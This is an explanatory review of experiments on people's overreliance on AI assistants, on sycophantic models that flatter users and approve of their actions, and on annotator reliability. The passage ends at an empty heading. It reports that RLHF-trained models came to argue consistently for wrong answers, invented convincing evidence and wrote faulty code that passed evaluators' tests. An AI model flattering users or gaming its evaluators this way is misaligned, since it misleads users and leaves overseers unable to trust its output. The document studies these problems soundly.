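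Theta gave one fixed reply, whereas people can ask a chat assistant follow-up questions. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions by talking to ChatGPT. Its first reply was right in 34 of 48 tasks, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and the participant agreed with it in nine. The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence went up in 19 cases and down in eight.

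### Saying how sure the model is

An assistant could also tell people when it is unsure, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that models seldom did. They put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of the replies expressed any certainty or doubt. When asked how sure they were, most of the models used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. These models were from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

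The same researchers then tested how people read such phrases. They showed 25 participants a question about a country's capital and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The participants chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later. They chose to rely on it about 90% of the time after confident openings and to look it up about 90% of the time after doubtful ones. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" as often as on confident ones. So an answer with no expression of confidence or doubt sounds certain, and the models gave such answers by default.

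People can learn to use an assistant's confident and doubtful wording when that wording is reliable. Another 25 participants played 50 rounds in which they saw the full answer and decided whether to rely on it. They scored a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and were told after each round whether the answer was right. When confident wording always came with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones, they made the correct choice 97% of the time. A different group saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and chose correctly only 86% of the time in the last 30, even though the wording was reliable again by then. Seeing five doubtful right answers had no lasting effect, and people who saw those chose correctly 98% of the time afterwards. The researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people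 who weren't trying, so these figures are probably slightly too high.

In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Sunnie Kim and other researchers found that people relied less on an answer that began with a first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but" than on one with an impersonal hedge. Less reliance can also hurt users. If a hedge on every answer lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by 10 points each, a user of a model that is right 80% of the time loses 8 points on the right answers and gains 2 on the wrong ones. Hedges help only when they appear mainly on wrong answers.

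Zhou and colleagues traced the missing hedges to training with human feedback. Before this training, GPT-3 and Llama 2 used doubtful phrases more often than confident ones, and the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In four public sets of preference data, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the replies that annotators rejected and 4.47% of the ones they chose. This difference is small and comes from only a few datasets, but it is consistent with the reward model's scores, so annotators' preferences may work against users who need to know when to check an answer.

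The effect of even a well-placed hedge depends on context. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 50 participants each, using the same trivia game with the answer hidden. In one, each participant played with two assistants, one mostly confident and one mostly doubtful. Both used some of the same middling phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". People relied on these phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful assistant, presumably because "pretty sure" is strong language for an assistant that usually says "maybe". In another experiment, people relied on confident openings 90.1% of the time for college mathematics and 83.3% for law.

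In the experiment on friendliness, greetings ("I'm happy to help!") raised reliance by only 1.68% on average. Participants who came to see an assistant with greetings as more competent relied on it more, with a 30% difference between groups of participants. This difference is a correlation between perceived competence and reliance, so it doesn't show how a greeting would affect someone's reliance. Because participants never saw the answers, none of these three experiments could measure $R_c$ and $R_w$ separately. They show that wording and context affect reliance in general.

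### Clarifying questions

In the Oxford trial, people left out symptoms, and an obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask about them. Asking may have a drawback, however. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make three everyday choices each, such as finding an apartment or a smart lock, with advice from a chat assistant. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement that the participant could see listed next to the chat. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, recommend a lock suited to that, and mention that delivery would take two weeks.

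| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted a faulty recommendation 60% of the time if the fault was in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about, and 43% if it was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. But the recommendation also fitted their stated preference on that topic, which could have reassured them without any conversation. The experiment can't separate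 the two explanations.

The questions look worthwhile under the formula. They raised acceptance of good recommendations by 15 points and of bad ones by 13, so they would help on balance if the assistant was right more than about 46% of the time. The formula fits loosely here, since participants who turned down a recommendation often wanted something else for personal reasons and hadn't noticed the fault. Some of the extra acceptance was also justified, because recommendations made after questions matched people's preferences, while the others matched them only by luck.

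A developer can't plant errors in real customers' conversations, but could look for signs of overreliance in how customers behave. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (CHI 2026) compares records of how people interacted with an assistant to measurements of how much they overrelied on it. It identifies five patterns of behavior associated with overreliance, as a first step towards detecting it during a conversation. Reading time alone probably won't be enough, because people in Zheng and colleagues' group that had answered questions spent about as long on faulty recommendations as on correct ones.

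### What people can do once the assistant is gone

The formula treats each question separately, but $R_w$ also depends on whether people know enough to spot a mistake, and they may learn less if an assistant does the work. Several experiments from 2026 let people use an assistant, then tested them without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes an experiment in which 585 people solved mathematics problems. Those with an AI assistant did better while they had it. Once it was removed, they solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more, though the difference in skipping could be chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this kind of study, reports that assistance lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants. Those trials appear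 to include this experiment. An effect of that size would put the average assisted person at roughly the 34th percentile of the unassisted group.

The same review describes two studies with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both studies, people who used the assistant to understand the material did well, while those who had it produce the work did worse or lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

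That pattern is plausible, but people chose how to use the assistant, so weaker or less interested learners may simply have asked for more finished answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) came closer to controlling for this by varying the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But participants still chose whether to ask, so the comparison between those who did and those who didn't has the same weakness. People's scores with help also overestimated how well they would do without it, a mistake that an employer or teacher who sees only assisted work could easily make.

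*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which participants diagnosed the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then answered questions about the task without it. Those who used the assistant did no worse on the questions, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions came immediately and concerned the same task, so they tested whether people understood their own answer. The mathematics experiment instead gave people new problems. Someone can often describe a good explanation a minute after reading it but still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

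All these results concern learning over a short period. They don't show whether people lose skills they already have, such as a doctor's ability to make a diagnosis, after years of using an assistant.

### Measuring reliance in open conversation

Most of these experiments have a right answer and a moment when the user accepts or rejects the AI's answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what people do with chat assistants has neither. It says measuring overreliance should become central to developing and deploying language models. Its authors include HCI researchers (among them Kim and Liao, who ran the Theta experiment), a member of OpenAI and two people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

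These experiments define overreliance as a behavior, distinct from trust. Someone can trust an assistant and still check its work, or distrust it and use its answer anyway to save time. The simplest measure in older experiments was agreement, the share of answers on which the user and the model match, but it counts someone who already knew the answer as relying on the model. To exclude such cases, some researchers asked people to answer before seeing the advice, then counted how often they switched. For numerical estimates, they used the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the model's answer that a person moves. If you guess that a jar holds 100 sweets, the model's answer is 200 and you settle on 150, the weight is 0.5.

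Ibrahim and colleagues see three gaps in these measures, each tied to a difference between chat assistants and older systems that gave a single label.

| Feature of chat assistants | What goes wrong with older measures | What Ibrahim and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation over many turns | There is no single moment of acceptance, and early suggestions can shape what the user asks later | Track how much the user adopts from turn to turn |
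| Long replies that are partly right | A user may accept one claim and reject the next | Compare the user's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph |
| Use for almost anything | Career advice or emotional support has no answer key | Ask whether users reached their goals and how they are doing, if necessary weeks later |

Someone choosing between options A and B might be persuaded by the assistant's argument for A and still pick B. If reliance is measured by agreement, this person would be counted as not having relied on the assistant at all.

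They generally recommend using more than one measure, judging outcomes for people instead of outputs, and collecting supporting evidence such as whether users opened sources or asked follow-up questions. Under the outcome approach, a person overrelies if they rely on the assistant and don't get what they wanted. They underrely if they go without it, fail, and would have succeeded with it. This approach handles tasks without an answer key, but it can count bad luck as overreliance. Someone who follows sound career advice and then loses the job in a recession would count as having overrelied. Researchers also can't observe whether a person who went without the assistant would have succeeded with it, so they can only estimate underreliance by comparing groups. Adoption measures can show that a user kept 80% of the assistant's text, but not whether that was a mistake.

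The paper also acknowledges that there is little evidence of widespread harm so far. It attributes this partly to the lack of good measures, and says that waiting for proof would be a mistake when the harms could be slow, such as losing the habit of critical thinking. It includes a count of overreliance in 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and the number grew as AI spread. Three language models labeled the reports, which covered AI systems of all kinds, and anything that involved too little checking counted as overreliance. The number could also have grown because more people used AI or more people reported problems. The experiments above are better evidence that people accept wrong answers, though they don't show how often this hurts anyone.

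### When it makes sense to accept nearly everything

If a user can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and so accepts both at the same rate $R$, their accuracy is $pR + (1-p)(1-R)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. When the model is right more than half the time, the user's accuracy rises with $R$, so their best policy is to accept everything, even though this gives them an $R_w$ of 100%, the worst possible score for overreliance. Many participants in the trivia games were probably in this position, since Zhou and colleagues chose capitals that hardly anyone knows.

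Such a user could check the answers, but that takes time. If each check takes a minute and catches half of the mistakes, the user catches one mistake every 10 minutes with a model that is right 80% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it's one every 40 minutes, which is reasonable for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work that treats reliance on a model as a response to limited time and attention. The total number of accepted mistakes can also fall while overreliance rises. In the invented example, the user accepted 14 wrong answers in every 100 answers. With a 95% model and an $R_w$ of 90%, the user would accept 4.5.

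This is a good argument against treating a high $R_w$ as proof that users are foolish, and it applies to the Theta experiment, where nobody told participants that half of the answers were wrong. It's a weaker reason not to worry, because it needs a value for $p$, and users don't have one for the question in front of them. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often about an obscure disease or a badly described symptom, yet sound the same as it does on easier questions. Ibrahim and colleagues add that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more convincing and harder to catch. They also answer the comparison with calculators, which weakened people's mental arithmetic somewhat but did little harm. A calculator is almost always right and replaces one narrow skill, while people use language models for writing, judgment and reasoning, which they also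 need to notice the model's mistakes.

The argument also covers only mistakes that users can't see. Anyone who read Theta's reply about Brazil could see both population figures, and Zheng and colleagues' participants had the list of requirements next to the recommendation. At the end of that study, the researchers pointed out each planted fault and asked whether people had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where people said they had, they had still accepted the faulty part. Some of them may have decided that the fault didn't matter because the lock wasn't going to be installed.

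## Experiments on how sycophantic assistants affect people

In most reliance experiments, the model's mistakes were unrelated to what the participant already believed. A sycophantic assistant makes mistakes that agree with its user's beliefs, and those are the ones the user is least likely to catch. Bowman and colleagues noticed in 2022 that their model went along with participants' misunderstandings, but they hadn't set out to study this. Researchers have since deliberately made some assistants more agreeable than others and measured the effects on users.

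### Agreeing with a claim and approving of a person

"Sycophancy" covers two behaviors. A model shows factual sycophancy when it agrees with a false claim because the user made it, such as that Nice is the capital of France. It shows social sycophancy when it affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The second term comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). A model can be socially sycophantic by disagreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", a test for agreement would find no sycophancy, but the model has told the user what they probably hoped to hear.

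Researchers can test for factual sycophancy with an answer key. They ask a question, argue for a wrong answer and count how often the model abandons a right one. Questions about conduct have no such key. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the example of someone who left bags of trash on a tree branch because a park had no bins. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." A human replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash with them. Neither reply is plainly wrong on the facts, so an accuracy benchmark can't show which is better.

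Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how little such a benchmark detects. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas through a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. The objective persona put accuracy above agreement. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons the user might be right before raising concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona agreed even when the facts contradicted the user. The baseline had no persona instruction, so the model behaved as it ordinarily does.

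| Persona | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy after a user argues for wrong answers | Replies that validate the user | Conflicts in which it clears both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% | 62.7% |

All four personas score about the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because the test doesn't include users who say what they want to hear. The other columns also measure different things. The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often, but the hard one kept far fewer correct answers under pressure.

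The last column reports a test that doesn't require knowing who was at fault. Naveed and Fain gave the model both sides' accounts of 1,591 conflicts, one at a time, and counted how often it told both narrators that they weren't at fault. Sometimes neither side is at fault, which may explain part of the objective persona's 19.4%, but a rate of 62.7% is harder to explain that way.

### How often models take the user's side

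Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how models compare with people. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, in the spring and summer of 2025. The prompts consisted of:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human reply;
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum on Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum's verdict was yes;
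- 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful action, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, GPT-4o labeled each reply, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that approve of the user's action}}{\text{replies that approve} + \text{replies that disapprove}}$$

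People approved in 39% of the advice cases, and the models' average approval rate was "48% higher". The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

News reports differ on what that last figure means. Futurism's *Paper Finds That Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly Sycophantic* gives it as "49 percent more likely", which is a relative increase. If so, the models approved of about 58% of actions in the advice cases (39% × 1.48). If the figure is a difference in percentage points, they approved of about 87%.

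Cheng and colleagues never use the term "percentage points", but their chart shows that this is how they measure the differences. For the advice requests, they label each model's bar with "the difference from the 39% human baseline". They label the bars for the Reddit posts in the same way, and a ratio would be impossible there because the human baseline is 0%. The 49% figure seems to combine the two sets, as Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports, since it is close to the average of their differences, 48 and 51. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did on the advice requests, and reading the 49% as a ratio understates the finding.

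The figure leaves out most replies, because its formula counts only those that clearly approve or clearly disapprove. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests took a clear stance. Cheng and colleagues dropped the rest because their two trained annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply approved or disapproved, but only 49% of the time when they also had to tell implicit approval from neutrality. When the researchers counted clear approval as a share of all replies, most models still approved more than people did on the advice requests, but two small ones (Mistral-7B and a version of Qwen) approved less.

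The 51% on Reddit posts is weaker evidence than it looks, because every post in the set had the same verdict and random answers would have scored 50%. The result shows that models often disagree with the forum. Showing that they favour the user would also require their verdicts on posts where the forum sided with the poster. Asking for the model's view of both sides of a conflict, as Naveed and Fain did, tests this more directly. The baseline is 0% because the researchers selected the posts by their verdict, so it doesn't mean that no human would have taken the poster's side. They report that their result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

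### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with preregistered analyses and 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts, chosen because the forum blamed the poster and GPT-4o didn't. Each participant read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version rewritten to side with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

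In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The conflict had to closely resemble one of four templates, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner. That requirement ruled out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited.

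| Effect of the approving assistant, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, as one would expect of people who already had a view of what happened. Judging by the percentages, average willingness to repair after the live chat was about 4.4 out of 7 with the approving assistant and 4.9 with the disapproving one, so both groups were still somewhat inclined to make amends.

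Neither tone nor perceived authorship changed these effects. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions." Participants rated advice higher for quality and trust when they thought a person had written it, but its verdict influenced them just as much when they thought an AI had. Labeling advice as AI-written would therefore probably not protect anyone. Participants also didn't seem to notice the slant. In the live experiment, 7% of those who talked to the approving assistant described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% for the disapproving one.

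One possible reason for the effect is that the approving assistant asked users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving assistant did.

The paper concludes that sycophancy makes people less willing to repair a conflict, but its design supports a narrower claim. There was no neutral assistant, and participants rated themselves only after the conversation. The gap between the groups could therefore come from approval making people less willing to repair the conflict, disapproval making them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

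*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later paper, because blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologize. But it makes it more likely that a good part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving assistant.

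The live experiment also can't show whether anyone's judgment got worse. The researchers deliberately chose templates in which a reasonable person could side with either party. The imagined conflicts had Reddit's verdicts for comparison, but the participants' own conflicts had none. Some of the people who became more confident that they were right may have been right, and the disapproving assistant condemned participants whether or not they were right.

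The researchers asked participants how willing they were to apologize, but did not observe whether they later did. The closest evidence of behavior is the messages participants wrote for the imagined conflicts. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the messages apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. But nobody was going to receive these messages, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, just after an assistant had told them which it was.

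### Opinions and problems

Naveed and Fain also summarize an experiment by Rathje and other researchers (2025) in which talking about politics with a sycophantic assistant left people with more extreme and more certain views. Their own study had more mixed results. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four personas. Participants changed their rating of the statement in about 37% of the discussions, and this rate didn't differ significantly between personas.

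Changes in confidence did differ between the personas. People became less sure of their view in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, 3.6% of those with the baseline, and 7.0% and 9.7% of those with the two sycophantic personas, so doubt didn't simply fall as agreement rose. The difference across all four personas narrowly missed statistical significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests. At most, this suggests that ordinary assistants rarely give people a reason to doubt their views.

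Sycophancy can do measurable harm when a task has a right answer. In a 2026 CHI conference paper, Bo and other researchers found that a sycophantic assistant hindered novices from correcting their misconceptions while solving technical problems. Naveed and Fain did not find a similar effect on writing. In their second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about the wrong pair of headphones and one about a noisy neighbor, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between personas.

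The two results are compatible if the effect of sycophancy depends on how much the user relies on the assistant to spot a problem. Most adults can tell whether a complaint about headphones is clear, but a novice with a misconception has nobody else to point it out. Naveed and Fain concede that their task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Another language model also did the grading, and it may have missed differences that a person would notice.

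### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

People return to an assistant many times, and between conversations they talk to friends who may disagree with it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how repeated use affects those friendships in five preregistered studies. The participants, 3,075 people in the US, held 12,766 conversations with versions of GPT-4o.

Their design answers the main objection to Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The sycophantic assistant agreed with users and supported their views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without instructions to do so, the neutral assistant's replies were edited in a second pass that removed any validating language. Two of the studies added a challenging assistant that questioned the user's reasoning. All versions had the same instructions about tone.

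The first three studies each took place on a single occasion. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted more emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and more validation (0.64) from a person than from an AI, but about as much practical advice from either. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with an assistant, and the sycophantic one scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and validation, the two things people had most wanted from those close to them. In the third, 592 people talked to an assistant and then predicted how a conversation with a friend, partner or relative about the same matter would go. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations)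 and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26). The researchers did not check these predictions against real conversations.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. A control group used no assistant, and each of the others had 12 conversations with an assistant that was either sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The researchers wrote 16 topics for them to choose from, all about questionable actions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that the assistant's approval could do some harm. They reset the chat history between conversations.

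| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic assistant, compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the assistant when seeking advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |
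| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |

Only one of the four primary outcomes, whom participants preferred to ask for advice, changed significantly. Satisfaction, whose drop gives the paper its title, was an exploratory measure, though a preregistered one, and it fell by a fifth of a point. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users, which is true if the effects are real and last. They say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

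One experiment suggests that a sycophantic assistant raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants who used the neutral assistant felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For those who used the sycophantic one, the difference was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers controlled only which assistant people used, so something else that changed along with the gap could explain the link.

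### Whether people prefer sycophantic assistants

Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the approving assistant's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They call this a perverse incentive, because companies have a reason to build assistants that agree with users even though the agreement does harm.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled assistants and picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who chose the challenging one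 to say that their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective.

Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective persona lower than the rest. On a five-point scale, its average for respect was 3.66, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. But the ordinary baseline had the highest averages for satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective persona) and trust (4.26, against 3.73). Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the baseline on any of these ratings.

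The studies compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Naveed and Fain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the conversation | A conflict, imagined or real | A personal situation | Policy questions |
| Least agreeable assistant | Condemns the user's actions | Questions the user's views | Judges claims on their merits |
| Ordinary assistant included | No | No | Yes |
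| Measure of preference | Ratings of one assistant | A choice after trying three | Ratings of one assistant |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we account for how sycophantic ordinary assistants already are. Naveed and Fain's baseline agreed with users' stated views between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. Their finding can therefore be restated as a preference for an ordinary assistant over one that condemns the user. Naveed and Fain similarly found that people preferred the ordinary assistant to a more critical one.

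The evidence supports the claim that people rate an assistant lower when it withholds agreement, but not that more flattery always pleases them more. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after a public backlash against its flattery, which also suggests that there is a limit. A company whose assistant already agrees most of the time still has little incentive to make it agree less, because that could lower its ratings, even though more agreement wouldn't raise them. Some preference data also favors agreement, so training on people's ratings could keep an assistant as agreeable as it already is.

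A company might avoid that loss if people object to how an assistant disagrees rather than to disagreement itself. The studies don't settle this. Naveed and Fain's prompts changed agreement and conversational style together, and they say they can't separate the two. The objective persona's ratings fell most for respect, which suggests that people objected to its manner. But Ibrahim and colleagues kept the instructions on tone identical, and people still preferred the assistant that agreed. Cheng and colleagues varied tone directly and found that it changed little except moral trust, meaning participants' belief in the assistant's integrity. However, they compared only warm and neutral wordings of the same verdict, not tactful and blunt ways of telling someone they are wrong. Adding warmth may also increase agreement, because training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

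None of these experiments asked people to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unpleasant right one. Naveed and Fain used benchmarks to measure accuracy and conversations about policy to measure satisfaction. Participants in those conversations could not see which persona was more accurate. People might be more forgiving of an assistant that disagreed with them if they later learned it was right.

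### When affirmation is what a person needs

Someone who has done nothing wrong may need to be told so. A stern reply doesn't help a person who blames themselves for a breakup or who has finally refused a relative's unreasonable demand. The endorsement rate can't distinguish such cases from flattery, because it counts every approval and compares the total with human responses. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that approval in response to general advice requests may not always be harmful.

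Of the 3,027 human replies behind the 39% figure, 39 came from professional advice columnists and the rest came from Reddit, mostly from the comments with the most votes. Strangers who write for an audience may be harsher than a friend would be, and nobody measured how often friends approve. A model could approve more often than Reddit's top commenters and still be closer to what a sensible friend would say, but for that to be true of a model that approves about 87% of the time, friends would have to be very approving. The human standard also mainly reflects American norms, as the researchers point out, and all the participants in these experiments lived in the United States.

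The three-week study partly supports both sides of the argument. People with the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful, and in the shorter study its practical advice scored as well as the neutral assistant's. But the longer-term benefits that usually come with support from other people, such as greater humility, didn't appear. Participants' emotional well-being over the three weeks didn't differ between the assistants. In the researchers' content analysis, the sycophantic assistant's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of others.

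That last result matters because many of these conversations concern someone who isn't there. The partner who wasn't told about the art show also has a stake in the advice, which the user's ratings don't measure. In all of these experiments, researchers collected ratings only from the person who had talked to the assistant. An experiment that also questioned the other party to the conflict, before and after, could show whether the assistant's approval had helped the user stand their ground or had kept the other person from getting an apology.

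## How reliable annotators' judgments are

Annotators are in much the same position as the participants in these experiments. They rate replies, usually with little time to check them. They can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one, and they may prefer a reply that agrees with the person who asked. Their mistakes spread further than a user's because RLHF trains the assistant on their ratings.

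Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and annotators approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% of all answers. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and annotators approve 60% of them. Total approval rises to 70%, but the model is still wrong half the time. Approval would have risen by the same amount if the model had become right 75% of the time and the annotators had judged as before. A developer who tracks only approval can't tell which of these happened.

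### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34 tests.

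The researchers used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each to imitate good answers and kept a copy. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score on a reward, which came in three versions:

- for reading, a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments;
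- also for reading, a general reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models;
- for programming, a point for each program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

People judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, students who knew Python, had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped careless or inaccurate candidates after a trial round, and they paid more for correct judgments.

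| Task and reward | Rise in total approval | Approval of wrong answers, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but according to the paper's summary, approval of wrong answers rose by "24.1%" in reading and "18.3%" in programming. These are percentage points; in relative terms, evaluators approved wrong answers about 60% more often. With the task-specific reward, readers misjudged 58.5% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

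Evaluators' comments and the answers suggest how this happened. Before the reinforcement learning, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Afterwards it argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the one written before passed 58.3%, but evaluators more easily recognized the earlier one as wrong. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after the training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, and readers used the full three minutes for both versions.

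### The dispute over this experiment

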